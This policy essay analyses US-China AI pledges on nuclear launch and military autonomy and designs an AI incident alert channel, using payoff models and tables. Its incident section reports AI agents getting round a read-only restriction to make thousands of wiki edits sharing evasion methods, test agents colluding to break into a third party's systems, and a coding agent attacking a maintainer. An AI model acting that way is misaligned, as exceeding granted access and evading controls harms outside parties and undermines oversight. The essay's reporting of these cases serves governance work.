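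His explanation is persuasive for the United States, but it's less clear that China is in the same position. China's Foreign Ministry calls the country's nuclear command "highly centralized", and the command exists to ensure the "strictest" execution of the commission's orders. Leaders who hold authority so tightly have an excellent reason not to hand it to software. But if only a few people can order a launch, an enemy might try to prevent one by killing them, which is the fear that produced Perimeter. China has hardened, mobile and airborne command posts to guard against this, and they are probably a better solution than automation. Still, it would be rash to assume that nobody in Beijing has considered a system like Perimeter.

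### If China automated in secret

Suppose China affirmed the Lima sentence and secretly built a system that could launch nuclear weapons without a human decision. A false alarm could start a nuclear war, but the United States would face the same danger if China had built the system without affirming anything. Bd therefore depends only on what the United States did differently because of the pledge.

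The United States changed almost nothing when it agreed at Lima to keep humans in control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. The 2021 commission had described human authorisation as existing policy, and the Nuclear Posture Review put it in writing two years before Lima. The United States didn't cancel a weapon, give up a sensor or slow its use of AI in early warning. A ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), however, would leave the United States with worse warning than China if the United States complied and China cheated.

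Bd could still fall slightly below zero in a crisis. American planners might assume that a person in Beijing would pause over an ambiguous warning, and so take a risk they would otherwise have avoided, such as bombing a radar site. They can prevent this by planning as if the pledge didn't exist.

The pledge could disadvantage the United States more in the future. McGuire is "profoundly worried" that better sensors and AI will make it impossible to hide missile submarines, perhaps within five to ten years. Vaddi doesn't think this is close. If it happened, the United States would rely more on weapons that it had to use quickly or lose, and keeping a promise to wait for a human would begin to put those weapons at risk. The United States could then withdraw, since the pledge has no legal force.

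China would also gain little by cheating. A secret automatic launch system could not deter an attacker who didn't know about it. It might save a few minutes, enough to launch some missiles before their silos were hit, but Chinese leaders would have to accept the risk of a computer error starting a war in which their own cities would be among the first destroyed. Keeping the decision in human hands looks like the better choice for both governments, whatever the other does. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument, that the use of nuclear weapons will always depend ultimately on politics.

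Bc is probably small, because the pledge mostly describes what both governments were going to do anyway, but it isn't zero. Shanahan warns that the mere belief that a rival is reducing human oversight could be destabilising, and a public denial from national leaders reduces that risk a little. China rarely says anything about nuclear policy, so an opening statement has some value to future negotiators. Because Bd is so close to zero, even a small benefit makes signing worthwhile.

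### When the person only approves

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm and told his superiors so. His job was to assess warnings, which the Lima sentence does not cover. A government could replace him with software and still comply with the sentence's wording, as long as its leader made the final decision.

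The main objection to the pledge is that by the time a leader decides, machines may have detected the attack, judged it real and drawn up the responses, so that the human decision amounts to agreeing. Shanahan stresses *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which gets worse under stress and time pressure. He also worries about AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems outside NC3, because its conclusions may reach a leader who doesn't know that AI produced them.

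Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, argue that promises to keep the launch decision under human control create a false sense of security. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, imagines commanders under pressure choosing from an algorithm's list of options, which omits the more creative solutions.

Vaddi answers that decision support is meant to give the president better information and more time. He adds that nuclear states have designed their systems so that the outcome no longer depends on one officer refusing to turn a key. People also make bad assessments, and Shanahan is just as wary of leaders who dismiss a machine in favour of gut instinct. Whether AI makes a mistaken launch more or less likely depends on how well a military tests it and how much time the leader has.

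The objection is right that the pledge achieves little. It doesn't show that signing the pledge is dangerous, unless officials treat it as a reason to stop worrying about the other five steps.

### Going further

*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, lists reasons governments may resist a stronger agreement, including fast-moving technology and a wish to keep their options open. It argues that these obstacles are smaller than people claim, because militaries absorb new technology slowly.

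The easiest step would be to agree on what "human control" means. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* notes that states broadly accept the principle but have no shared definition. A useful definition might specify that the person deciding must have time to think, see some evidence that did not pass through the AI, and be able to refuse. It could be added to the joint glossary of nuclear terms, which the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including the United States and China, have published in two editions. A definition needs no verification, because the other side loses nothing if a government agrees to it in bad faith.

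Saltini and Pan suggest that the two countries instead agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10 million per year, whatever mix of people and machines achieves it. They took the method from civil nuclear power, where American regulators decided in 1986 that a large radioactive release should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Analysts estimate such a risk by multiplying the probability that something goes wrong by the probability that each safeguard then fails.

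With invented figures, suppose an AI system reports a false attack once every ten years. Other sensors fail to correct it one time in 1,000, duty officers miss it one time in 100, and the leader orders a launch one time in 100:

0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00000001

That is 1 in 100 million per year, well under the ceiling. If the officers and the leader all rely on the same AI summary, and as a result the officers miss the error half the time and the leader launches one time in ten, the risk rises to 1 in 200,000 per year, 50 times the ceiling. Both cases have a human in the loop, so the Lima sentence covers both cases equally.

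The weakness of the proposal is that nobody knows the real figures. Saltini and Pan concede that governments may find the risk impossible to quantify with confidence. They also argue that a broad safety goal is more practical than detailed rules, which would be very hard to verify. But a rival's accident estimate is surely no easier to check, since one government would have to study the other's most secret systems. Neither government needs to do this, because making its own systems less accident-prone makes it safer even if its rival invents a number. That would change only if meeting the ceiling meant giving up warning or speed that the rival secretly kept.

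Kimball's proposals include regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, independent audits, and a move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Longer decision times would do more to reduce automation bias than any wording about keeping a human in the loop. But a country that gave up the ability to launch quickly could be badly exposed if its rival only pretended to do the same, so this step would need verification. Audits are one form of verification, but they are unlikely for now. Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* concluded that the checks needed for meaningful transparency do not look practical in the short term.

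McGuire would also be comfortable, for the foreseeable future, with a ban on fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems. The United States has none, and he thinks they might add little to its existing missiles and crewed aircraft. American officials have long complained about Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, partly because of the risk of accidents. The ban would need careful drafting because every ballistic missile guides itself after a crew launches it. It would probably target vehicles that carry a nuclear warhead on patrol and can choose for themselves when or where to use it.

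Cheating on this ban would be hard to detect. Satellites can photograph an uncrewed submarine in port, but they can't show whether it carries a nuclear warhead or whether its software can launch one without human permission. Today the honest side would lose little, because it would be giving up a weapon it doesn't have and has little interest in. If large submarines became easy to find, though, scattering warheads among many small uncrewed ones might become attractive, and a government that had kept to the ban would be years behind one that had cheated. The two countries could sign the ban now without verification, as long as it expired or came up for review within a few years.

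## Human involvement in other military decisions

Keeping a person in charge of nuclear launch puts the honest side at almost no disadvantage, because neither government wants software to start a nuclear war. In November 2026 Trump and Xi apparently extended the idea to other military decisions. This can put the honest side at a serious disadvantage, because in a conventional battle a side that waits for a person to decide may lose to one that doesn't.

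### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The only detailed account comes from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC the day after the meeting. Lawder and Chiacu quote him describing the agreement in three ways: humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

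He seems to have meant these as one promise, but they differ greatly. Under the first, a drone could not select and hit a truck by itself. Under the third, a person would have to order an invasion, but software could then choose every target. The second is somewhere in between, depending on what counts as "major".

Trump said less than Xi. He said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). He also said they had discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The two men sounded far apart in public, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) suggests.

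In the Chinese account, Xi called for AI in general to stay "always under human control". Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026) had already reported the same phrase after the September summit. Xi's call is compatible with what Bessent described, but it doesn't show that Xi agreed to anything about weapons.

The Shenzhen military pledge so far rests on one American official's description of a conversation. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks contained the pledge. By contrast, both governments' accounts included the nuclear sentence from Lima. More than a week after the Shenzhen talks, neither side had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

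### Why speed changes the payoffs

In conventional fighting, autonomy can help in every engagement, because machines react faster than people and one person can supervise only a limited number of them. A thousand drones that find their own targets may need only a few supervisors instead of a thousand pilots.

Jamming adds to the advantage. If an enemy jams the radio link between a drone and its pilot, the drone must act by itself or fail. A former official from the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on these weapons argues in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine has made AI-enabled weapons necessary for this reason.

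Suppose 20 attack drones approach an air base at 50 metres per second, about the speed of the Iranian-designed Shahed drones that Russia fires at Ukraine. The base's radar detects them 3 kilometres away, so the defenders have 60 seconds. Their gun needs 3 seconds to aim and fire at each drone and, for simplicity, never misses. A remote operator approves each shot by radio, which takes 1 second over a clear link and 7 seconds when jamming forces messages to be sent several times.

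| Rule for the gun | Time needed | Drones stopped, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Fires without approval | 3 seconds each | 20 |
| Approval for each drone, clear link | 4 seconds each | 15 |
| Approval for each drone, jammed link | 10 seconds each | 6 |
| One approval for the whole attack, jammed link | 7 seconds once, then 3 seconds each | 17 |

Unlike the nuclear pledge, an agreement to give up automatic fire is a prisoner's dilemma. If one government complies and its rival doesn't, 14 more drones hit the complying government's base than would have without the agreement, while the rival's base stops all 20. Each side stops 14 more drones by dropping the approval step, whatever the other side does.

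Joint compliance might still be worthwhile because it makes accidents less likely. If a government valued that lower risk as much as stopping seven drones, the break-even chance of its rival complying would be 14/21, or about 0.67. Few officials in Washington or Beijing would think the other side that likely to keep a promise they can't check.

With a single approval for the whole attack (the last row of the table), the honest side loses only three drones' worth of defence, and the break-even chance falls to 0.3. But an operator who approves twenty shots at once checks each one less carefully, so joint compliance is probably worth less too. The defenders could also connect the operator to the gun by cable, which no jammer can block. That is easy at an air base but much harder for a drone hunting tanks 50 kilometres behind enemy lines, where the pressure to let the machine decide is greatest.

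### The same weapon with a different setting

Satellite images can show how many missile silos a country has, but not whether a drone needs human permission to fire. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* points out that many existing weapons fit several of the Pentagon's definitions, depending on their mode, such as C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells. A weapon like this can wait for an operator or fire by itself with the same radar, gun and ammunition.

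An inspector with access to the code could confirm what it did at the time of the inspection, but the owner could install another version afterwards. Militaries would also be very reluctant to grant that access, because code that shows how a weapon recognises targets also shows how to fool it.

Watching the weapon in use doesn't establish whether a human approved the strike either. Victims who see a drone dive and explode can't tell whether someone far away pressed a button. Intelligence officers might become suspicious if drones kept hitting moving targets under heavy jamming, but the owner could say that an operator had chosen each target before the link failed.

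The physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a partial solution in 2013. Each weapon would record the evidence that a person had approved an attack, and the owner would give an outside body a cryptographic fingerprint that doesn't reveal the record's contents. If someone later questioned the attack, the owner would have to produce the record, and the fingerprint would show whether it had been altered since. This would make it hard to invent an approval afterwards, but it wouldn't stop a government from faking approvals at the time or keeping a second fleet of weapons that kept no such records.

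Cheating could therefore stay hidden from the day of signing until the first day of a war. The honest side can limit the damage by developing and testing an automatic mode and leaving it switched off. If it has trained people to use this mode, it can respond within hours of discovering the cheating. This offers real protection, though the first hours of a war over Taiwan might matter more than most. Both sides would also own weapons they could use to break the pledge at any moment, so each would have good reason to suspect the other.

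### How both governments could claim to comply

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets out American policy on autonomy in weapons. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

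The directive requires senior officials to give some autonomous weapons an extra review before the Pentagon develops or fields them. It exempts some supervised systems that defend bases and ships from fast or massed attacks. It doesn't ban autonomous weapons, as Lawfare explains, though people often assume it does. Nor does it require a human in the loop, although *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (Providence, 2024) reports that many officials have told audiences that it does.

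The phrase about human judgment has no agreed definition. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) recalls that American diplomats in 2016 called the vagueness deliberate, because the right amount of judgment varies with the situation. To show the trouble this causes, Tan describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm to destroy a particular formation of tanks, which scatter before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, or who would be responsible if they hit something else.

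In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has done so. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the update should also treat targeting software as a weapon, since the decision about what to strike may be made there rather than in the drone.

China's position sounds stricter, but it covers only a narrow class of weapons. In 2018 China told the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons that it favoured a ban on using them, though not on developing them. Its paper for the talks gave these weapons five characteristics: they are lethal, operate without human control throughout the whole task, cannot be stopped once they start, kill regardless of the circumstances or target, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. In 2022 China called weapons with these characteristics "unacceptable", and said that highly autonomous weapons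 could be acceptable if people could suspend them at any time.

The ban is usually read as covering only weapons that have all five characteristics. On that reading, it covers almost nothing that an army would want, because no commander would buy a weapon that attacks anyone and can't be switched off. Similarly, *So Just What Is a Killer Robot* notes that Britain's 2011 definition required a machine to understand "higher level intent and direction", so it described weapons that no state was likely to build.

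| Weapon | Under the US directive | Under China's definition | Under the Shenzhen pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone whose operator approves each target | Semi-autonomous | Acceptable | Complies |
| Swarm sent against one tank formation | Semi-autonomous, until the tanks scatter | Acceptable if someone can recall it | Complies if launching the swarm counts as involvement |
| Drone that searches an area for any armoured vehicle | Autonomous, needs senior review | Acceptable if someone can recall it | Same argument |
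| Base defence gun that fires by itself under supervision | Autonomous, but exempt from review | Acceptable | Complies if defence is not a "major" action |

Even if both countries bought everything in the table, Washington could truthfully say that its weapons allow appropriate human judgment, and Beijing could truthfully say that people can suspend its weapons. The United Nations talks have run into the same problem for more than a decade. Most states there accept a definition close to the Pentagon's, but Palayer and Bruun (2025) report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that the group still couldn't agree on one in 2024, partly because states disagreed about how to describe the human role.

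The Pentagon does not seem to expect the pledge to slow it down. In September Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). After the Shenzhen meeting, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for creating it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Chinese military has talked for years about preparing for "intelligentized" warfare. All of this is consistent with the pledge if a person gives the first order.

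### What the pledge could still achieve

The best argument for the pledge is that it could prevent an accident from becoming a war. For example, American and Chinese drones might be shadowing each other near Taiwan when one misreads a sudden turn as an attack and fires. The other side's drones could fire back before anyone in either capital knows what happened. A person might have waited a few seconds longer and seen that it was a mistake. Autonomy is also more likely to go wrong in the conditions that make it most useful. The original directive listed jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of unintended attacks, as the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) noted at the time.

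A human in the loop doesn't always help. In 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait misidentified a British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, trusted the system and shot the plane down, killing both airmen. Critics at a hearing in Washington this September warned that AI targeting may now move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A pledge that only requires someone to press a button would probably prevent few such accidents.

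The pledge could also give each government a standard to cite when it complains. If a Chinese drone sank an American ship, Beijing might blame the software. But it would have promised that a person is always involved, so it would have to accept that someone was responsible or admit that it had broken the promise. The United States would struggle to cite a promise that exists only in Bessent's interview, so the two governments would first have to publish the pledge in the same words.

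That sentence could be his third version, which requires a person to make the decision to launch any major military operation. Such operations take days or weeks to prepare, so waiting for a human decision wouldn't delay them significantly, and the honest side would lose nothing if its rival cheated. But the rule wouldn't achieve much, since neither government is likely to let software start a war on purpose.

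A rule for peacetime encounters would do more. Each side could promise that, outside an armed conflict, none of its weapons will fire on the other's crewed ships or aircraft unless a person has approved that particular shot. Automatic defences could still shoot down incoming missiles and drones, so the air base in the example would lose none of its protection. Neither side could see how the other's weapons were set, but a breach that mattered would be obvious because a weapon would have fired on a crewed ship or aircraft. A cheat would gain little unless it was already planning a surprise attack, and a government planning one would have little need to use software as an excuse. This version would keep most of the protection against accidental escalation without restricting the use of weapons in wartime. Uncrewed vehicles are a harder case, because both sides will want to be able to shoot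 at them quickly.

The two governments could also promise safeguards that each wants anyway. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft law that would require American autonomous weapons to let operators intervene or shut them down, and to keep records of how they selected targets. It would also set up a repository of failures and near misses. The committee that approved the draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, so it evidently didn't think these safeguards would lose battles. Jamming could block an order to stop, but a weapon could disarm itself after a set time without contact. If China promised the same safeguards and cheated, the United States would still have weapons less likely to kill its own soldiers, and records to show what its drones had done.

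## How an AI incident channel would work

The military pledges limit what AI systems may do, while an incident channel is for when a system has already done something nobody wanted. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had two such incidents in 2026.

In the first case, which began in May, the company assigned web research to AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) and allowed them to read the internet but not write to it. The agents found an old feature on a dormant German programming wiki that let them write anyway, and they made about 17,000 edits there, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. In the second, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found one another through a shared store of software packages, and about 700 spent several days breaking into a third party's systems.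 *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) compares the two cases and repeats the investigators' warning that their automated analysis may overstate how well the agents coordinated.

Suppose the third party had been a Chinese bank. Its security staff might have seen hundreds of attackers working together for days from American servers, and Chinese officials could easily have concluded that the US government was behind it. A short message from Washington might have changed their minds.

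### What the two governments have said about the channel

Bessent proposed the channel to the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Bessent presented this as a line of communication rather than anything like a treaty. The American side kept chip export controls out of the discussion, which was sensible because either government could otherwise hold up a warning system to win a trade concession.

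Trump and Xi agreed to a channel later that week. But *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reports that in early October Bessent was still planning to propose a notification process, which he said he thought Beijing would accept, so the two governments had probably settled little beyond the channel's existence. Bessent said the talks had covered AI agents that escape control, and criminals or terrorists who use AI for cyber or biological attacks. He thought China was interested partly because Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese data to the American company Anthropic.

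On 10 November, Bessent described a direct channel for the US and China to alert each other to "serious incidents", The Straits Times reported. That phrase sounds broader than "national security events", though he may not have intended a change. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* added that the channel would cover incidents involving each country's own models.

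That rule would work badly for *open-weight models*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. If a criminal in a third country attacks American hospitals with a Chinese open-weight model, Beijing may know nothing about it. A better rule would make whichever government has the information responsible for passing it on, wherever the model came from.

Any AI incident channel needs eight steps: detection, a report to the government, a decision to notify, the message, authentication, acknowledgment, follow-up and closure. The two governments still have to agree on what triggers its use, who staffs it and how quickly they respond.

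### Getting from a company to its government

The company that runs the agent, an outside researcher or the victim may be the first to notice an incident. The company can monitor the agent but often can't see the damage, and the victim can't see where the damage came from. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call this "detection asymmetry" in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* and point out that the companies with the early evidence have the least reason to report it. With an open-weight model, there may be no company monitoring the agent.

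Even a willing company needs to know what to look for. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, suggests that before releasing a model, companies write a "national security case", a structured argument backed by evidence that the model won't, for example, help an amateur carry out a serious cyberattack. Anything that later weakens a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the company would have 24 hours to tell a federal agency.

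This way, nobody has to wait for harm. But Ortega's proposal covers only publicly released models, and the second OpenAI incident happened during a test. Ortega accepts that companies could also write such cases for internal use, and after 2026 they probably should.

American law doesn't yet send AI incident reports directly to the federal officials who would use the channel. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act requires reports to that state's authorities within 72 hours, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). A state official in Sacramento or Albany therefore has to realise that an incident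 matters to China and pass the report on.

SB 53 also leaves out some incidents. The theft of a model's trained parameters counts only if it leads to actual harm. Gomez and colleagues found that an incident without confirmed harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around its controls. An agent that broke into a Chinese company's network without hurting anyone might never appear in a report.

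In China, reports should reach the central government more directly, because the rules are national. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. That September, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI, which sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. China's general rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, require most network operators to report serious incidents within four hours.

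Zhang and colleagues note, however, that China's AI rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes. It is also unclear whether a Chinese company would have to report an agent that was damaging only foreign networks.

### The decision to notify

Once a government knows about an incident, somebody has to decide whether to tell the other side. If the president decides, the message carries weight but may arrive days late. If a committee of agencies decides, any of them can object. Intelligence officers may not want to reveal what they know, and trade officials may not want to spoil a negotiation. A duty officer with a list of events that trigger a message would be fastest, but might hesitate to report an embarrassing incident without asking a superior.

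Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution equipped for this kind of work. It describes an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people with power aren't the ones who can test advanced models. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows the most about testing but can't stop a company from releasing a model. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the center's new head after four days. The Treasury leads the talks with China, but with a small staff and little experience in AI.

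China's foreign and commerce ministries can negotiate, but they can't direct the security services, the economic planners or the army. The Asia Society concludes that without capable agencies, an endorsement by the two leaders "produces a channel rather than a process", and cites the 2024 Geneva talks as a precedent.

The argument is strongest for the stage after the first message, when technical staff have to work out what happened. The warning itself requires much less technical expertise. An officer needs to know that an American agent is loose on Chinese networks, but not how to evaluate the model.

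Gomez and colleagues tried to write down what the triggers should be. They drew on rules from public health, finance and nuclear safety, and arrived at eight criteria, which officials would go through in order:

1. Was AI a cause of the incident?
2. Do existing rules exclude incidents of this kind, such as military ones?
3. Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal its parameters, or did its developer lose control of it? If so, escalate at once, even if nobody has come to harm.
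4. Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, assess them together.
5. What kind of harm has it done, and does the harm reach the top two of five levels of severity?
6. Does containing it require countries to coordinate?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Was it a near miss that exposes a weakness elsewhere?

"Escalate" means that the incident needs international coordination, "alert" that other countries should hear about it or may need help, and "discard" that it needs no international response. The researchers tried the criteria on ten cases:

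| Incident | Result |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Anthropic's Claude for espionage | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised fake images of people in huge numbers | Escalate |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left its database exposed | Alert |
| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm among many users | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
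| Indian authorities disrupted an alleged ricin plot, with no confirmed AI role | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly didn't warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-generated fake news | Escalate |
| A network linked to Russian military intelligence seeded AI training data with propaganda | Escalate |

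The researchers sorted the cases by judgment and acknowledge that other assessors might have sorted some differently. Their criteria are for international coordination in general and fit a channel between two rivals less well. Three of the five cases marked "escalate" were operations linked to a government, and the United States would be very unlikely to use the channel to tell China about China's own hackers. The coding agent that targeted a maintainer is closer to what Bessent described, but it led only to an alert. Excluding military incidents would also be a mistake, since a runaway cyber agent built by one of the two militaries might be the most dangerous incident the channel had to handle.

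The third criterion is the most useful for Washington and Beijing. It follows the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill. Most other definitions require harm to have occurred. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines an AI incident as an event with consequences such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure or property loss. An agent that had entered a power company's network but not yet switched anything off might not count, although that would be the best time to send a warning. The same publication examined 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

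### The message and the reply

The two sides could communicate by phone, in free-form text or on a fixed form. A phone call is quick, but interpreters can garble technical details. Free-form text takes time because every agency wants to edit it. A form whose fields both sides have translated in advance avoids most of these problems, as long as it leaves room to describe something unexpected.

The receiver needs to verify that a message is real. Software can imitate a minister's voice, and an escaped AI agent might send a false all-clear. The two governments could use dedicated equipment that signs each message cryptographically, and confirm by calling a number they had exchanged in person. Neither the equipment nor the phone line should depend on networks that the incident might take down.

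Some of the agents in the second OpenAI incident used cryptographic signatures to check whom they were dealing with, and two governments should be able to do the same. But the agents still organised themselves around a false belief about how OpenAI would judge their work. Simon takes this as a reminder that verifying who sent a message doesn't make the message accurate.

An automatic receipt shows only that a machine got the message. A person should also reply, perhaps within 30 minutes, giving their name and promising to look into it. The reply shouldn't say whether the receiver had already spotted the attack, because that would show how good its monitoring is. Acknowledgment fails if nobody answers, as has happened on older lines between the two countries, or if the person who answers can't say anything without permission. Regular tests would expose both problems. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy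 (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes.

After that, the sender should give updates at fixed times even if it has learned nothing new, because silence after an alarm is worrying. Technical staff from the two sides could also talk directly. This would solve problems faster, but each side would be tempted to ask questions more about the other's models than about the incident.

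Finally, somebody has to declare the incident over. If the sender can do this alone, it may do so early to end the embarrassment. If both sides have to agree, the receiver may keep the incident open for leverage. The simplest solution is to leave disputes about blame to other talks and have the sender say what it has stopped, while the receiver says separately whether the attacks have ended.

### A message for one case

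Suppose an American company's agent gets out of a test and starts breaking into the networks of Chinese logistics firms. The first message could be this short:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Number, time and type | US-001, 14:20 UTC, first alert |
| Urgency | Needs action now |
| What is happening | An AI agent from an American company is breaking into computers in China |
| Intent | The US government did not order or approve this |
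| Known targets | Three logistics firms, named in the attached list |
| How to recognise it | Internet addresses and account names that the agent uses |
| What the sender has done | The company shut down its servers at 13:50, but copies may be running elsewhere |
| What the sender asks | Block the listed addresses, keep the logs and say if the attacks continue |
| What the sender doesn't know | Whether the agent has copied data or entered other networks |
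| Next update | By 16:20 UTC |
| Contact | Duty officer's name and call-back number |
| Legal status | This alert does not admit fault |

The last field is based on the European Union's code of practice for AI companies, under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Without a similar provision, government lawyers would probably delay the first alert.

The message leaves out the names of the company and the model, how the agent escaped, and what else it can do. China could start blocking the attack without these details. Any unfixed software flaw the agent is using would be the hardest thing to leave out. If American officials described the flaw, China could protect its networks, but its hackers could also use it against everyone else. The officials could instead report the flaw to the software's maker and send China only the signs of an attack.

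### When a warning serves the sender

A government that finds its own company's agent attacking the other country can warn or keep quiet. Suppose retaliation would cost it 100. If the other side traces the attack without having received a warning, there is a 15% chance that it will retaliate. If it has received one, the chance is 5%. Sending the warning also costs 3 in embarrassment and lost secrets. With q as the chance that the other side would trace the attack anyway, the expected costs are:

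Warning: 0.05 × 100 + 3 = 8

Silence: q × 0.15 × 100 = 15q

Sending a warning is better than staying silent if q is above 8/15, or about 0.53. If q is 0.8, the sender's expected loss is 12 if it stays silent and 8 if it sends a warning. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the other government would send warnings too. The sender benefits because it is less likely to suffer retaliation for something it didn't mean to do.

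On these figures, a government that expects to escape notice does better by saying nothing. If q is 0.2, it loses 5 more by warning than by staying silent. But the agent might also spread back to the sender's own networks, and the sender would then want help stopping it. If that help were worth 6, the loss from warning would fall to 2, and warning would be better whenever q was above about 0.13. The calculation also leaves out the risk that the other side discovers the attack months later and takes the concealment as proof that the attack was deliberate.

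For other kinds of incident, the balance can be quite different:

| Incident | What the sender gains by warning | What the report gives away |
|---|---|---|
| A company's agent attacks the other country | Less risk of retaliation, and help in stopping the agent | That the company lost control |
| Criminals attack both countries with an open-weight model | Help in catching them | Perhaps how the sender tracks them |
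| Someone steals an unreleased model | Perhaps help in finding it | That the model exists and its developer's security failed |
| A model shows a dangerous new ability in a test | Little, unless the rival's models will soon have it too | The ability |
| An accident harms only people at home | Almost nothing | The weakness behind it |

The stolen model is the most awkward of these cases, because the other government might be the thief. A warning would then reveal that the theft had been noticed, which might prompt that government to hide the evidence.

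### What the receiver risks

If one government never sends a warning, the other is no worse off than it would be without the channel, as long as it monitors its own networks as closely as before. The risk is that its officials will take silence as a sign that nothing is wrong and monitor less closely.

A false warning could do more harm. A government might report a nonexistent AI agent to make its rival disconnect a port's computers, or to see which systems the rival rushes to protect. It might also use the channel to disguise its own attack, reporting that a company's agent had escaped while its hackers attacked a power grid. Governments can already make this excuse, but a formal alert might make it more credible.

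However, sending a warning as an alibi can work against the attacker. Accurate internet addresses help the victim block the attack, and if the addresses are false, the victim will probably notice that the attack is coming from somewhere else. The receiver can protect itself by checking each message against its own records and reserving judgment about who was responsible. It should take only the precautions it would take after a similar tip from a source it didn't trust. If it follows these rules, a dishonest partner will mostly just waste its staff's time.

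### Voluntary, mandatory or tiered notification

Under a voluntary rule, each government sends only what it chooses. This is safe for the sender, but officials may keep quiet even when a warning would serve their country, because nobody wants to admit the accident. A mandatory rule requires governments to report every serious incident, even when disclosing it hurts the sender more than it helps. A tiered rule requires some notices and leaves the rest to each government's discretion.

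Suppose that each country has two incidents a year that spread to the other and ten serious ones that stay at home. Suppose also that a warning about an incident that spreads benefits the sender by 4, as in the earlier example, and the receiver by 6, while a report about an incident that stays at home harms the sender by 3 and benefits the receiver by 2. Under the voluntary rule, cautious officials send only one of the two warnings. Under the tiered rule, they have to send both, and they send nothing about the incidents that stay at home.

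| Rule | Yearly gain if the rival reciprocates | Yearly gain if the rival stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | 10 | 4 |
| Tiered | 20 | 8 |
| Mandatory for all serious incidents | 10 | −22 |

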